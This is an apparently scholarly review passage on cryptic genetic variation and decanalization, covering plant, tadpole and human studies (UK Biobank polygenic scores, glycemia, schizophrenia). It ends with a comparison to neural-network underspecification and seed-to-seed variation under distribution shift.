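Riley and colleagues note that Noble and colleagues found much the same split in 2019, with genetic variance falling in half-sibling studies and rising in full-sibling ones. Maternal effects could produce this split, because doubling the variance among full-sibling families gives V_A plus half the dominance variance plus twice the variance due to mothers. Suppose dominance is absent, V_A falls from 4 to 3 in the new environment, and the variance due to mothers rises from 1 to 3. A half-sibling study would correctly show genetic variance falling from 4 to 3, but a full-sibling study of the same population would show it rising from 6 to 9.

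The spadefoot result is therefore the kind that most needs checking with half-siblings. A rise in a broad-sense estimate is not necessarily a maternal effect, though, because dominance and epistasis can also change with the environment. The two types of study also used different species and conditions, so the breeding design may not be the only reason their results differ.

### Survival and development time on Mount Etna

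Some of the disagreement may arise because studies measured different traits. In 2017 Piotr Rowiński and Björn Rogell reported that severe stress increased genetic variance, relative to the mean, in animals' life-history traits such as survival and fecundity but not in their morphology. In *Increased adaptive potential in novel environments can be predicted from genetic variance*, Greg Walter and colleagues found a similar contrast within single species of *Senecio*.

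One of the two species grows low on Mount Etna and the other high up. The researchers mated 36 to 38 sires of each species with a similar number of dams and obtained 202 families. They then planted about 25 seeds from each family at each of four elevations from 500 to 2,000 metres, for a total of 19,232 seeds. They glued each seed to a toothpick so that they could track it.

Additive genetic variance (V_A) in survival was close to zero in each species' native range and higher at the elevation that was novel to it. In contrast, V_A in development time, the number of days a seedling took to grow ten leaves, was more than twice as high in the native range as in the novel environment, where it was near zero. The evidence for this change was marginal in the high-elevation species.

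Deaths may have contributed to the fall. Only about a quarter of the low-elevation species' seedlings established at 2,000 metres, and development time could not be measured for those that died early. The high-elevation species mostly died after establishment, so missing seedlings are a less likely explanation for its result.

Survival has two outcomes, so the threshold problem applies here too. Plants that differ in hardiness can all survive in mild conditions, so those differences affect survival only at a harsh site. Walter and colleagues divided the genetic variance by the square of average survival, because the response to selection depends on fitness relative to the mean. If survival fell from 95 to 50 percent and the V_A of an underlying hardiness stayed the same, this measure would rise 54-fold. Part of the rise on Etna could therefore come from the higher death rate.

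The alleles involved may also have had effects in the native range. In both species, families that developed faster there survived better at the novel elevation. The correlation was significant for families but not for sires, which were fewer. If the correlation holds, these alleles already affected a visible trait, and selection could have acted on them before the plants were exposed to the new conditions.

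The cross-elevation correlations for survival were all above 0.7 in the low-elevation species, so its families kept much the same ranking, and mainly the differences in survival between them grew. An earlier experiment with *Senecio*, *Hidden genetic variation in plasticity* (2023), found that genetic variance in fitness tripled in the novel environment, but the genotypes that did best there had done worst at the native site.

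Average fitness in that experiment fell by 87 percent, which could drive a population extinct before it adapted. Suppose plants at home leave an average of two surviving offspring each, so that plants at the new site leave 0.26, and that V_A in relative fitness is 0.3. Selection then raises average fitness by about 30 percent per generation. Even if V_A stays that high, it takes six generations for plants to leave an average of more than one surviving offspring each. By then, a population of 1,000 plants has shrunk to about 16.

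Riley and colleagues cite a 2021 study of desert locusts in which stress increased additive genetic variance (V_A) most in the traits least related to fitness, so fitness-related traits do not always show the largest increase.

### When a new food meets crowding

A novel condition can also have opposite effects depending on what else is happening. In *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation*, Terry and colleagues fed detritus or shrimp to tadpoles of the eastern spadefoot (*Scaphiopus holbrookii*), kept in groups of three or eight siblings. They used eight egg clutches and measured one tadpole from each of 256 containers. Their heritability estimates were:

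| Trait | Groups of three: detritus, shrimp | Groups of eight: detritus, shrimp |
|---|---|---|
| Body length | 0.12, 0.09 | 0.18, 0.25 |
| Gut length | 0.49, 0.24 | 0.27, 0.66 |
| Jaw muscle area | 0.21, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.12 |
| Tail depth | 0.04, 0.26 | 0.06, 0.05 |

Eating shrimp raised the heritability of body length, gut length and jaw muscle area in crowded tadpoles but lowered it in uncrowded ones. All the tadpoles had unlimited food, so crowding must have acted through something other than hunger, such as smell or touch. *Spea* carnivores are most common in crowded ponds with plenty of shrimp, the combination that revealed the most variation in gut length in this experiment. An experimenter who tested only one density would have concluded that shrimp either releases or suppresses hidden variation, depending on the density chosen.

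The study's p-values, all below 10⁻¹⁵, greatly overstate the evidence because Terry and colleagues generated 10,000 simulated heritabilities for each treatment and compared them as if each were a separate observation. By this test, even the difference between 0.06 and 0.05 for tail depth is highly significant. The experiment had only eight families, and more simulations cannot make up for that. The reversal is not yet a firm result, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more families, preferably half-siblings.

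### What would show a role in natural adaptation

A rise in V_A shows that a population could respond to selection, but it does not show that hidden variation contributed to a past adaptation. To show that, biologists would need to find alleles in the ancestral population, or a close substitute, that have little effect in the old environment but change the trait in the new one. They would also need evidence that selection in the new environment favoured the change, and that the same alleles became more common there and account for the evolved difference. Otherwise, new mutations or alleles with visible effects in the old environment could have produced the adaptation.

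| Case | Variation revealed in the new environment | Match with an evolved difference | Evidence that selection favoured it | Alleles traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticklebacks | Yes, in body size | Yes, freshwater fish repeatedly became smaller | Indirect, from the repeated change | No |
| Spadefoots | Yes, but not shown to be additive | Partly: gut length, but not consistently jaw muscles | Indirect, from the specialised *Spea* carnivore | No |
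| Dung flies | Yes | Not established | Disputed | No |
| *Senecio* | Yes, in survival | None yet | Direct for survival, but not across a lifetime | No |

The sticklebacks come closest, because the hidden variation was in a trait that has evolved many times in the environment that reveals it. The cavefish case is similar, with hidden differences in eye size, but the genes responsible have not been identified. The spadefoot case relies on a living relative that has evolved separately since it split from *Spea*, so its hidden variation may differ from the common ancestor's.

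Researchers could extend the stickleback work by mapping the alleles in oceanic fish that affect size only at low salinity, then tracking their frequencies in newly founded freshwater populations. If these alleles consistently became more common in several lakes, that would be strong evidence that hidden variation contributed to the smaller bodies. Researchers would also have to find out how the alleles came to be in the sea. If freshwater fish had introduced them by breeding with oceanic fish, selection in fresh water would already have acted on them, even though their effects are hidden in salt water.

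## Human data: whether modern life exposes hidden disease risk

Researchers cannot raise human half-siblings in chosen environments, but most people's living conditions have changed greatly within a few generations. Many now live in cities, eat new kinds of food and spend their days indoors under artificial light. Over the same period, type 2 diabetes and some other common diseases have become more frequent, too quickly for changes in allele frequencies to be the main cause. In 2009 the geneticist Greg Gibson proposed that modern conditions had exposed hidden genetic variation.

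### Gibson's hypothesis

Gibson argues that millions of generations of stabilizing selection have kept blood sugar control, immune function and mental performance close to an optimum, according to the summary in *Decanalization mediating gene-environment interactions in schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders* (Burrows and Hannan, 2013). In *A Unified Theory of Complex Disease*, a section of his book *It Takes a Genome* (2008), he adds that people probably also evolved buffering. This would keep most of them below the threshold for disease even if they carry more risky alleles than average. In his account, modern diets, hygiene and stress disturb this buffering, and alleles that used to make no difference push some of their carriers over the threshold.

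If modern life exposes hidden disease risk, traits such as blood sugar should vary more in modern conditions than in traditional ones, and part of the extra variation should be heritable. Some alleles should also raise the risk of disease only in modern conditions. Fly experiments make the idea plausible, since changing the flies' diet can make extreme metabolic traits more common.

The ages of disease-associated alleles offer some indirect support. Queitsch, Carlson and Girirajan (2012), in *Lessons from Model Organisms*, point out that a surprising number of these alleles are ancestral, and that the protective versions arose later in human evolution. Recent harmful mutations therefore cannot explain much of the risk. But an ancestral allele could also have been useful in the past and become harmful when conditions changed, without its effects ever having been hidden.

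### Three ways to get the same rise in disease

Geneticists often treat a disease as the visible result of *liability*, a hidden quantity that combines all of a person's genetic and other risks. People whose liability exceeds a threshold have the disease, much as flies in the earlier model lost their crossveins. If liability follows a bell curve and 1 percent of people are ill, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A wider spread, a higher mean or a lower threshold can each raise that figure to 2.6 percent:

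| Change | Above the threshold for disease | As far below the original mean as the original threshold is above it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Standard deviation rises by 20% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Mean rises by 0.39 standard deviations | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Threshold falls by 0.39 standard deviations | 2.6% | 1% |

Diabetes can become more common because average liability rises, the threshold for diagnosis falls, or the spread of liability widens. Only the wider spread is decanalization. A new diet could raise the average by adding to everyone's risk, and doctors could lower the threshold by diagnosing milder cases, so a rise in the number of patients isn't enough to show decanalization. A wider spread would also produce more people with unusually low liability, but doctors don't record who they are. Even a wider spread need not come from hidden alleles, because differences in surroundings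 or developmental noise can also cause it.

### Polygenic scores in the UK Biobank

Nagpal, Tandon and Gibson (2022), in *Canalization of the Polygenic Risk for Common Diseases and Traits*, tested whether unhealthy conditions change the effects of people's genes. They analysed the 408,925 participants in the UK Biobank who described themselves as White British, out of about 500,000 people recruited at ages 40 to 69.

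They ranked these participants by *polygenic score*, an estimate of inherited risk. Earlier studies had compared many people's DNA to estimate how strongly each of many common alleles is associated with a disease or trait. A person's score is the sum of those estimates for the alleles that person carries. The score for body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) used 11,445 positions in the genome.

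Nagpal and colleagues then divided the participants into two groups for each of 151 exposures, including walking pace, household income and type of bread. For each group, they plotted how common a condition was at each percentile of the score.

Obesity rose with score in the same way among left-handed and right-handed people, from less than 5 percent at the lowest scores to about 20 percent at middling scores and more than 60 percent at the highest. People who ate a lot of beef were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to be obese, largely regardless of their score. Slower walkers were also more likely to be obese than brisk ones, but this gap grew with score, from almost nothing at very low scores to 20 points at middling scores and as much as 30 at high ones.

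In about a fifth of all comparisons, the gap between the two groups changed steadily with the score. A gap that widens as genetic risk rises looks like decanalization, but it can appear even if the exposure adds the same amount to everyone's liability.

### Why the scale matters

Suppose a polygenic score accounts for 10 percent of the variance in liability to the disease above with 1 percent prevalence, and a new environment raises everyone's liability by 0.39 standard deviations. The table compares people whose scores are two standard deviations below and above the average.

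| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the usual environment | 0.09% | 3.7% |
| Risk in the new environment | 0.34% | 8.4% |
| Increase in percentage points | 0.25 | 4.7 |
| New risk divided by old risk | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Increase in liability (standard deviations) | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The new environment increases disease risk much more for people with high scores when the increase is measured in percentage points, but more for people with low scores when it is measured as a ratio. It increases liability equally in both groups. All three descriptions are correct, so a claim that an environment strengthens or weakens genetic effects is incomplete unless the scale is specified.

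To account for this, Nagpal and colleagues calculated how far the two curves should diverge if the effects of score and exposure added together on the liability scale. The gap in obesity rates between slower and brisk walkers was 29 percentage points larger among people with very high scores than among people with very low ones. The model without interaction predicted 24 points, so additive effects can explain most of the pattern for walking pace.

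They treated an exposure as a candidate for decanalization if the observed divergence was at least two standard deviations greater than expected, and for canalization if it was at least that much smaller. Their list contains these numbers of exposures:

| Condition | Greater divergence than expected | Less divergence than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 3 | 0 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 6 | 0 |
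| Obesity, by body mass index | 6 | 5 |
| Obesity, by waist-to-hip ratio | 7 | 3 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 4 | 0 |

If the departures follow a bell curve, chance alone should put four or five of the roughly 100 exposures per condition outside these limits, in one direction or the other. That makes about 27 across the table, but the table lists 38. The numbers for coronary disease, depression and bowel disease are no higher than chance would produce, although almost all the exposures for coronary disease and diabetes leaned towards greater divergence. Many exposures measure related things, such as walking pace and the length of walks, so they are not independent evidence. Inflammatory bowel disease is the only immune disease in the study, so the immune part of Gibson's hypothesis has little support here.

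Nagpal and colleagues found a clearer pattern for body mass index when they analysed the measurement itself instead of classing people as obese or not. Of 126 exposures, 32 were associated with significantly greater genetic differences than expected and only two with smaller ones. Slow walking, daytime naps and low alcohol consumption had the largest effects. For waist-to-hip ratio, eight exposures were associated with greater differences and 20 with smaller ones. When people were classed as obese or not, as in the table above, the exposures were almost evenly split for body mass index and leaned towards greater differences for waist-to-hip ratio. The same participants can therefore seem canalized or decanalized depending on whether the trait is analysed as a measurement or a category.

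Even for a measured trait, the answer depends on what one expects without canalization. In a numerical example that Nagpal and colleagues give, body mass index follows

BMI = 15 + 12e^(score/4)

where the 15 units do not depend on a person's genes and the genes multiply the other 12. People with scores of +1 and −1 then average 30.4 and 24.4, a gap of 6.1. An environment that raises the 12 to 14 should widen the gap to 7.1. If the real averages turn out to be 32.5 and 26.2, the gap is 6.3. Genes now make more difference than they did before, which suggests decanalization, but less than the formula predicts, which suggests canalization.

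### What the scores can show about hidden alleles

Education showed the pattern closest to pure decanalization. About 35 percent of participants had a college degree, whether or not they lived in a deprived area. But the spread between low and high scorers was wider in deprived areas. People there in the lowest fifth of polygenic scores for education were 3 percentage points less likely to have a degree than people with similar scores elsewhere, and those in the highest fifth were 3 points more likely. Deprivation may not have caused this difference, because participants reported where they were living in middle age, and a degree affects where people can afford to live.

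Many of the health results have the same problem, because the disease may have caused the exposure. Nagpal and colleagues excluded five exposures, such as shortness of breath, that illness almost certainly caused, but others remain doubtful. Diabetes might make people walk slowly or nap during the day, and people with the highest scores might have the most severe cases. Having a father with diabetes was also associated with greater divergence, probably because families share risk alleles that the score misses. Nagpal and colleagues had no second population to check their findings in, and UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general public.

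A polygenic score is also poorly suited to finding cryptic variation because it consists of alleles with detectable average effects in people who already live in modern conditions. Any alleles that modern life had exposed would be in the score, but the data could not distinguish them from alleles that had always had effects. Every participant lived in modern Britain, and several of the flagged exposures, including sex and the mother's age, are not new in human evolution. The study can show that known genetic risks have larger effects in some groups than in others, but not that those risks were once hidden or that selection produced the buffering where effects were smaller.

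People with household incomes below £52,000 who were at the 25th percentile of genetic risk for diabetes had about the same chance of the disease, 4 percent, as people with higher incomes who were at the 75th percentile.

### Variants that make people vary more

Some alleles may change how much a trait varies among their carriers, which is distinct from changing its average. *A sibling method for identifying vQTLs* (Conley, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes the first attempt to find such a variant in humans, by Yang and colleagues. They standardized the body mass index of 133,154 people, squared each person's distance from the mean and looked for variants associated with larger squares. Variants in two genes, *FTO* and *RCOR1*, showed this association, but only one in *FTO* showed it again in a further 36,327 people.

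*FTO* is also one of the genes best known for affecting *average* body mass, which makes the result hard to interpret. If people with a certain genotype average 0.2 standard deviations above everyone else but are no more variable, their squared distance from the overall mean will be about 1.04 on average instead of 1. With 20,000 such people, the standard error is only 0.01, so an effect on the mean alone would look like a highly significant effect on the variance. Conley and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the method produces too many false positives of this kind.

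They proposed comparing siblings instead. For each pair, they calculated how much the two siblings differed and tested whether the difference depended on the number of copies of an allele that the pair carried. They also accounted for the pair's average body mass and the parents' genotypes, which removes most of the influence of family background. The method loses statistical power because two people provide only one data point. A variant in the gene *MAST4* was associated with variation in body mass in both the Framingham Heart Study and a study of Minnesota families.

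A real effect on variance could still have several causes. Carriers might respond more strongly to diet or exercise, develop less predictably, or be more sensitive to alleles elsewhere in the genome. The variant itself would release hidden genetic variation only in the last case.

Comparing people born in different decades would test Gibson's hypothesis more directly, because food and work have changed while allele frequencies have stayed nearly the same. Conley and colleagues note that sedentary habits alter the association between *FTO* and body mass, and that it may differ between generations and societies. If *FTO* had little effect before cheap food and desk jobs, it would be a good candidate for a formerly cryptic allele. If its effect grew in proportion to average weight, a change of scale would be enough to explain the increase.

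### Blood sugar and poverty in Argentina

Biologists also disagree about which modern conditions might remove buffering. Gibson emphasised industrial food and inactivity, while Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins had blamed the many stresses of poverty, most of which poor people cannot control. Petino Zappala, Folguera and Benitez-Vieyra (2022), in *Phenotypic decanalization driven by social determinants could explain variance patterns for glycemia*, compared these ideas using a national health survey. The survey measured participants' fasting blood sugar, so its results do not depend on who had already seen a doctor.

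Among the 4,115 urban adults in the analysis, blood sugar varied more between people with low incomes and little education. Levels above and below the healthy range were both more common among poorer people, as expected with a wider spread. The variation was not clearly related to diet, exercise, salt or alcohol, but participants reported these habits themselves, so errors could have hidden a modest effect.

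Blood sugar almost inevitably varies more in a group with more diabetes. Suppose that 95 percent of a group have blood sugar averaging 95 milligrams per decilitre, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the other 5 percent have diabetes and average 180, with a standard deviation of 40. The standard deviation for the whole group is about 23. If the share with diabetes doubles, it rises to 30, even though blood sugar varies no more than before among either healthy or diabetic people. Petino Zappala and colleagues found similar patterns after excluding people who had a diagnosis or were under treatment, but undiagnosed cases would have remained.

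The excess of low readings is harder to explain in this way, though irregular meals might contribute. The survey contained no genetic data, so even if poverty widens the distribution, the cause could be more varied living conditions among poor people rather than hidden alleles. Illness can also reduce income, and a single survey cannot show which came first.

### Mismatch without hidden variation

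Modern conditions could cause disease without exposing any hidden variation. *Evolutionary mismatch* means that traits or alleles suited to past environments do harm in a new one. For example, if everyone inherited a tendency to store fat efficiently, abundant food could raise the whole population's weight without changing how much people differ.

In a 2025 correction to *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, Lea, Clark and colleagues treat decanalization as one form of mismatch. Mismatch can also occur in traits that were never canalized. Selection may have made an allele common because it was useful, and the allele will stay common for some time after it becomes harmful. If the allele is fixed, studies that compare people's genomes cannot find it, because everyone carries it.

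The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions about alleles that still vary. Under decanalization, an allele that had little effect in the old environment has a larger one in the new. Under simple mismatch, an allele that affects fat storage may have the same effect on the body in both environments, and only the health consequences change. Lea and colleagues write that a shift in the optimum can lead to decanalization, but a new optimum by itself changes which trait values are healthy without increasing the differences between people.

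In some populations, some people still live by herding or farming while their relatives have moved to towns. Comparing these groups allows a better test than comparing two groups of modern Britons. Researchers could measure blood sugar or blood pressure in both places and check whether both very high and very low values are more common in town, and whether particular alleles have larger effects there. People who move may differ from those who stay, so the most convincing comparison would be between siblings, some of whom moved and some of whom stayed.

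### Schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders

In 2011 John McGrath, Anthony Hannan and Gibson extended the hypothesis to schizophrenia, and Burrows and Hannan later suggested that it might also apply to autism. The human brain enlarged quickly in recent evolution, so selection may have had little time to buffer its development. The brain also needs certain experiences at certain ages. The visual cortex, for instance, does not form normal connections if an animal cannot see during an early critical period. On this view, an unusual environment before birth or in childhood could expose alleles that would otherwise not affect the brain.

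The hypothesis predicts that alleles have larger effects in people exposed to known environmental risks, such as infection or vitamin D deficiency in the mother, city life, and stress or cannabis use in adolescence. It also predicts that the same early disturbance could lead to different disorders in different people, depending on which hidden alleles they carry.

Burrows and Hannan find support in epidemiology and in experiments on mice. Mice that lack the gene for the signalling protein PLC-β1 show some behaviours that resemble symptoms of schizophrenia. These abnormalities were most pronounced in standard laboratory cages, and some did not appear in mice raised with more stimulation and exercise. Burrows and Hannan suggest that the standard cage is a deprived environment that disrupts the mutants' development. The experiment is good evidence that the effect of this mutation depends on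 the environment. But researchers introduced the mutation, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether deprivation exposes natural variation.

The balance between mutation and selection can explain why a disorder persists without any change in the environment, if many genes contribute to it. Suppose 1,000 genes affect brain development, each with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵, and one harmful copy reduces a person's number of children by 10 percent. By the earlier formula, each gene's harmful alleles have a total frequency of 0.0001, so people carry an average of 0.2 of them across all 1,000 genes. Roughly one person in six would have at least one, in any environment.

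Patients with schizophrenia carry more rare deletions and duplications of DNA than other people. Queitsch and colleagues suggest that the extra deletions and duplications may be a sign of poor buffering and not the cause of the disorder, because reduced Hsp90 activity makes genomes less stable in several species. This would help to explain why the same deletion can accompany schizophrenia in one person, kidney cysts in another and no illness in a third.

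*Schizophrenia Genomics* (2022) reports that studies of both rare and common variants point to genes involved in the connections between nerve cells. Rare variants should not be concentrated in genes that matter to the brain if they are only a sign of an unstable genome, so this favours the view that many of them contribute to schizophrenia directly. It also weakens one of the original reasons for proposing decanalization, that known alleles explained so little of the disorder's heritability.

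Queitsch and colleagues proposed sorting people by how well buffered they are and searching for risk alleles among the least buffered. They acknowledged that nobody could yet measure buffering in humans. In later yeast experiments, inhibiting Hsp90 did not generally enlarge the effects of new mutations. This also makes it less likely that a single measure of robustness would predict how people respond to every kind of mutation.

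Changes in diagnosis make rising patient numbers harder to interpret, especially for disorders that clinicians identify from behaviour. A broader definition of autism would increase the number of cases, just as the lower threshold did in the earlier table. Researchers can remove this effect by applying the same criteria to people born in different decades, but any remaining rise could still reflect a higher mean.

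No study appears to have tested the psychiatric hypothesis directly in humans. *How do established developmental risk-factors for schizophrenia change the way the brain develops?* (Eyles, 2021) explains that early exposures are extremely difficult to study in developing human brains, so most of the evidence comes from animals. *Molecular Signatures of Schizophrenia and Insights into Potential Biological Convergence* (2025) describes placental evidence that pregnancy and birth complications interact with inherited risk. Decanalization requires such an interaction, but the interaction could also occur without any increase in variance or any previously silent allele.

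The UK Biobank results for depression come closest to a test, with two exposures on each side. The polygenic score for depression explains little of the risk, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. A stronger test would compare people with and without a particular prenatal exposure on a trait measurable in everyone, such as memory or cortical thickness. If the exposure causes decanalization, both unusually high and unusually low values should be more common in the exposed group, and relatedness between participants should account for more of the variance.

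## Comparison with artificial neural networks under distribution shift

A polygenic score is a simple trained model. Researchers fit it to one group of people and hope it also works in others. An artificial neural network is a much larger model, made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, but does not directly constrain its responses to other kinds of input. Selection has a similar limitation, since it acts on an allele only in the conditions a population encounters. Models that behave alike on familiar inputs might therefore differ on unfamiliar ones, much as genotypes do when a new environment exposes cryptic variation.

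### Different weights, same answers

Suppose a model has to recognise cows, and every cow in its training photographs stands on grass. Let x₁ be 1 if a photograph shows the outline of a cow, and x₂ be 1 if it shows grass. Both are 0 in training photographs without a cow. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct output is 1 for a cow and 0 otherwise. Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect answers on the training photographs.

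Most training uses *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Weights with more influence on the error move further. Here the outline and the grass always appear together, so their weights move by the same amount and the difference between them never changes. That difference depends on the *random seed*, a number that sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples.

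| Run | Starting weights | Final weights | Cow on grass | Cow on a beach | Grass, no cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, −0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.1, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last two columns involve a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training inputs and those the model meets later. The shift exposes differences between the runs that had no effect on the training photographs. The comparison with evolution pairs the following terms:

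| Evolution | Artificial neural network | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Final weights | Training produces the weights, whereas an animal inherits its genes |
| Phenotype | Outputs | One model can respond to every test input, but an animal develops only once |
| Population | Training runs with different seeds | Runs do not breed or compete |
| Selection in usual conditions | Training on a set of examples | Training calculates how to change each weight |
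| Novel environment | Distribution shift | A shift need not affect all of a model's inputs |

The parallel holds only if training runs agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If every run fails in the same way, the shift has changed the average output without exposing hidden differences.

The equations for selection and training also have a similar form. The response of several traits to selection is Δz = Gβ, where β describes the direction and strength of selection and G contains the traits' additive genetic variances and covariances. A small step of gradient descent changes a model's outputs by approximately Δf = −ηKg, where η is the step size, g describes how the error depends on each output, and K describes how far the outputs depend on the same weights. But G measures differences that already exist between individuals, while K measures how a single model would change,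 so the similar form does not make a set of training runs equivalent to a population.

### Canalization as over-fitting

A model *over-fits* when it learns accidental details of its training examples and so does worse on new ones. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, argue that canalization to past environments is the evolutionary version of this problem. They simulated gene networks that turned an embryonic pattern into an adult one. The adult pattern had four parts, each with two useful forms, giving 16 useful combinations. Selection favoured only three of these, one at a time, and they then checked which of the 16 the evolved networks tended to produce.

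The result depended on how often the favoured pattern changed. When it changed every two generations or so, the networks evolved a compromise that matched none of the three. When it changed only every four million generations, they produced only the first. When it changed about every 40,000 generations, they could produce all three, along with three others that selection had never favoured. As evolution continued at a similar rate of change, the networks fitted the past patterns better and better, but their fit to the full set of 16 improved at first and then got worse. Error on new examples rises in the same way when a machine-learning model over-fits.

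Two standard remedies, adding noise to the training examples and *regularization* (often a penalty on large weights or the number of connections), also worked in the simulation. Adding noise to the favoured patterns or penalising strong connections made the networks more likely to produce useful patterns they had not encountered. Penalising the number of connections let them produce all 16, although too heavy a penalty stopped them from learning anything.

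Kouvaris and colleagues conclude that evolution and learning share an underlying mechanism. Their results support this for the simulated networks, but the team built the useful patterns from parts that could vary independently. Sparse networks suit such patterns, and might not help if future environments favoured other kinds. The simulation also reveals little about cryptic variation, because its new environments change which pattern is best but not how genes produce it. They therefore cannot expose hidden differences between networks that produce the same pattern.

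The paradox of robustness implies that organisms accumulate layers of control, and Frank thinks this could leave them with deep, densely connected gene networks. Successful artificial neural networks are also deep and densely connected, and they often do well on new examples even when they over-fit their training data. Nobody has fully explained why. Frank conjectures that if such wiring makes a system good at learning, it may also have helped organisms adapt quickly to new challenges.

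He makes no claim about hidden differences between models or about their failures. His conjecture is also hard to reconcile with the simulation in which sparse networks did best. The conjecture and the simulation result could both be right if large networks behave differently from small ones exposed to only three patterns, but neither work tests this.

### Models that differ only in their seed

Machine-learning experiments provide more direct evidence. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. They illustrate the problem with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number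 of days a person stays infectious. This growth rate can be estimated from early case numbers, but β and D can't be estimated separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2 per day, but the share of the population infectious at the peak is 30 percent with the first pair and only 4.5 percent with the second.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from *structural* failure, in which the training examples reward the wrong behaviour. For instance, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and one diagnostic model learned to rely heavily on the marks. Models trained the same way should share this defect, because relying on the marks improves their performance in training.

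To look for differences between runs, the researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 versions of a larger model, BiT, which started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the final stage of training. They tested both sets of models on ordinary photographs, heavily distorted ones and ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

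| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The runs differed much more on some distorted photographs than on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly predicted accuracy on distorted ones. Choosing the run that scored best on ordinary photographs would therefore do little to ensure a good score on pixelated ones.

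The differences were partly visible on ordinary photographs, where two ResNet-50 runs gave different answers 16 percent of the time. For the types of object that appear in both collections, they disagreed on 25 percent of ordinary photographs and 51 percent of ObjectNet ones. Part of this rise occurs because less accurate models have more room to disagree. Two models that are each right 76 percent of the time can disagree on at most 48 percent of photographs, while two that are each right 26 percent of the time could disagree on all of them. Lower accuracy does not explain everything, because accuracy on ObjectNet varied between runs more than it would if errors were spread among the runs at random.

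D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times on general text, then *fine-tuned* each version 20 times, meaning that they trained it further on a specific task. The 100 resulting models were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but this similar accuracy hid differences in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between the models' gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another.

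Polygenic scores can be underspecified too. Many alleles are so strongly correlated that a score can use one in place of another and work equally well. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure by varying which of these alleles they used. The scores performed similarly in British participants, but their performance varied much more in other participants, and the correlation between their performance rankings in the two groups was only 0.14.

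### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of language models find small differences between runs on some measures and large ones on others. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the usual measure of error had a standard deviation of only 0.008 between runs of a model with 300 million weights. This spread was about the same whether the random seed changed the starting weights, the order of the examples or both. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 runs of models with 14 to 410 million weights and found that training generally followed a very consistent course, with a few outliers.

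Scores on particular tasks can be less stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights from eight seeds. Their accuracy on standard tests varied greatly even when only the starting weights differed, but a measure of how well they predicted text stayed relatively stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the error bar researchers usually report.

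Variation of this size can make one method look better than another by chance. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected medical imaging results in which the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 1 point for each of two methods, and the first scores 1 point higher in a single run of each, their formula gives about a 24 percent chance that the first is actually worse, even with an unlimited number of test images. The standard deviations came from datasets of only a few hundred images, so they may be smaller in larger datasets. They were also measured on familiar kinds of image, not under a distribution shift.

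Rare words are a closer match for weak selection on rarely used genes. Language models learn to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of five training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million weights. The runs' predictions became more alike while the models learned how common each token was, and less alike when the models began to use context. After about 2,000 training steps the predictions slowly converged again, though never fully in the smallest models. Average error fell throughout, so runs can diverge even while all of them improve.

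By the end of training, the runs agreed closely on common tokens but disagreed more on rare ones than they had at the start. A rare token contributes little to the average error, just as a rare environment contributes little to average fitness. But the starting point exaggerates the increase in disagreement, because untrained models agree closely when they all give every token nearly the same probability. Rare tokens also tend to be nouns and verbs, which are harder to predict. Fehlauer and colleagues report that their main results held when they analysed frequency, word class and predictability together.

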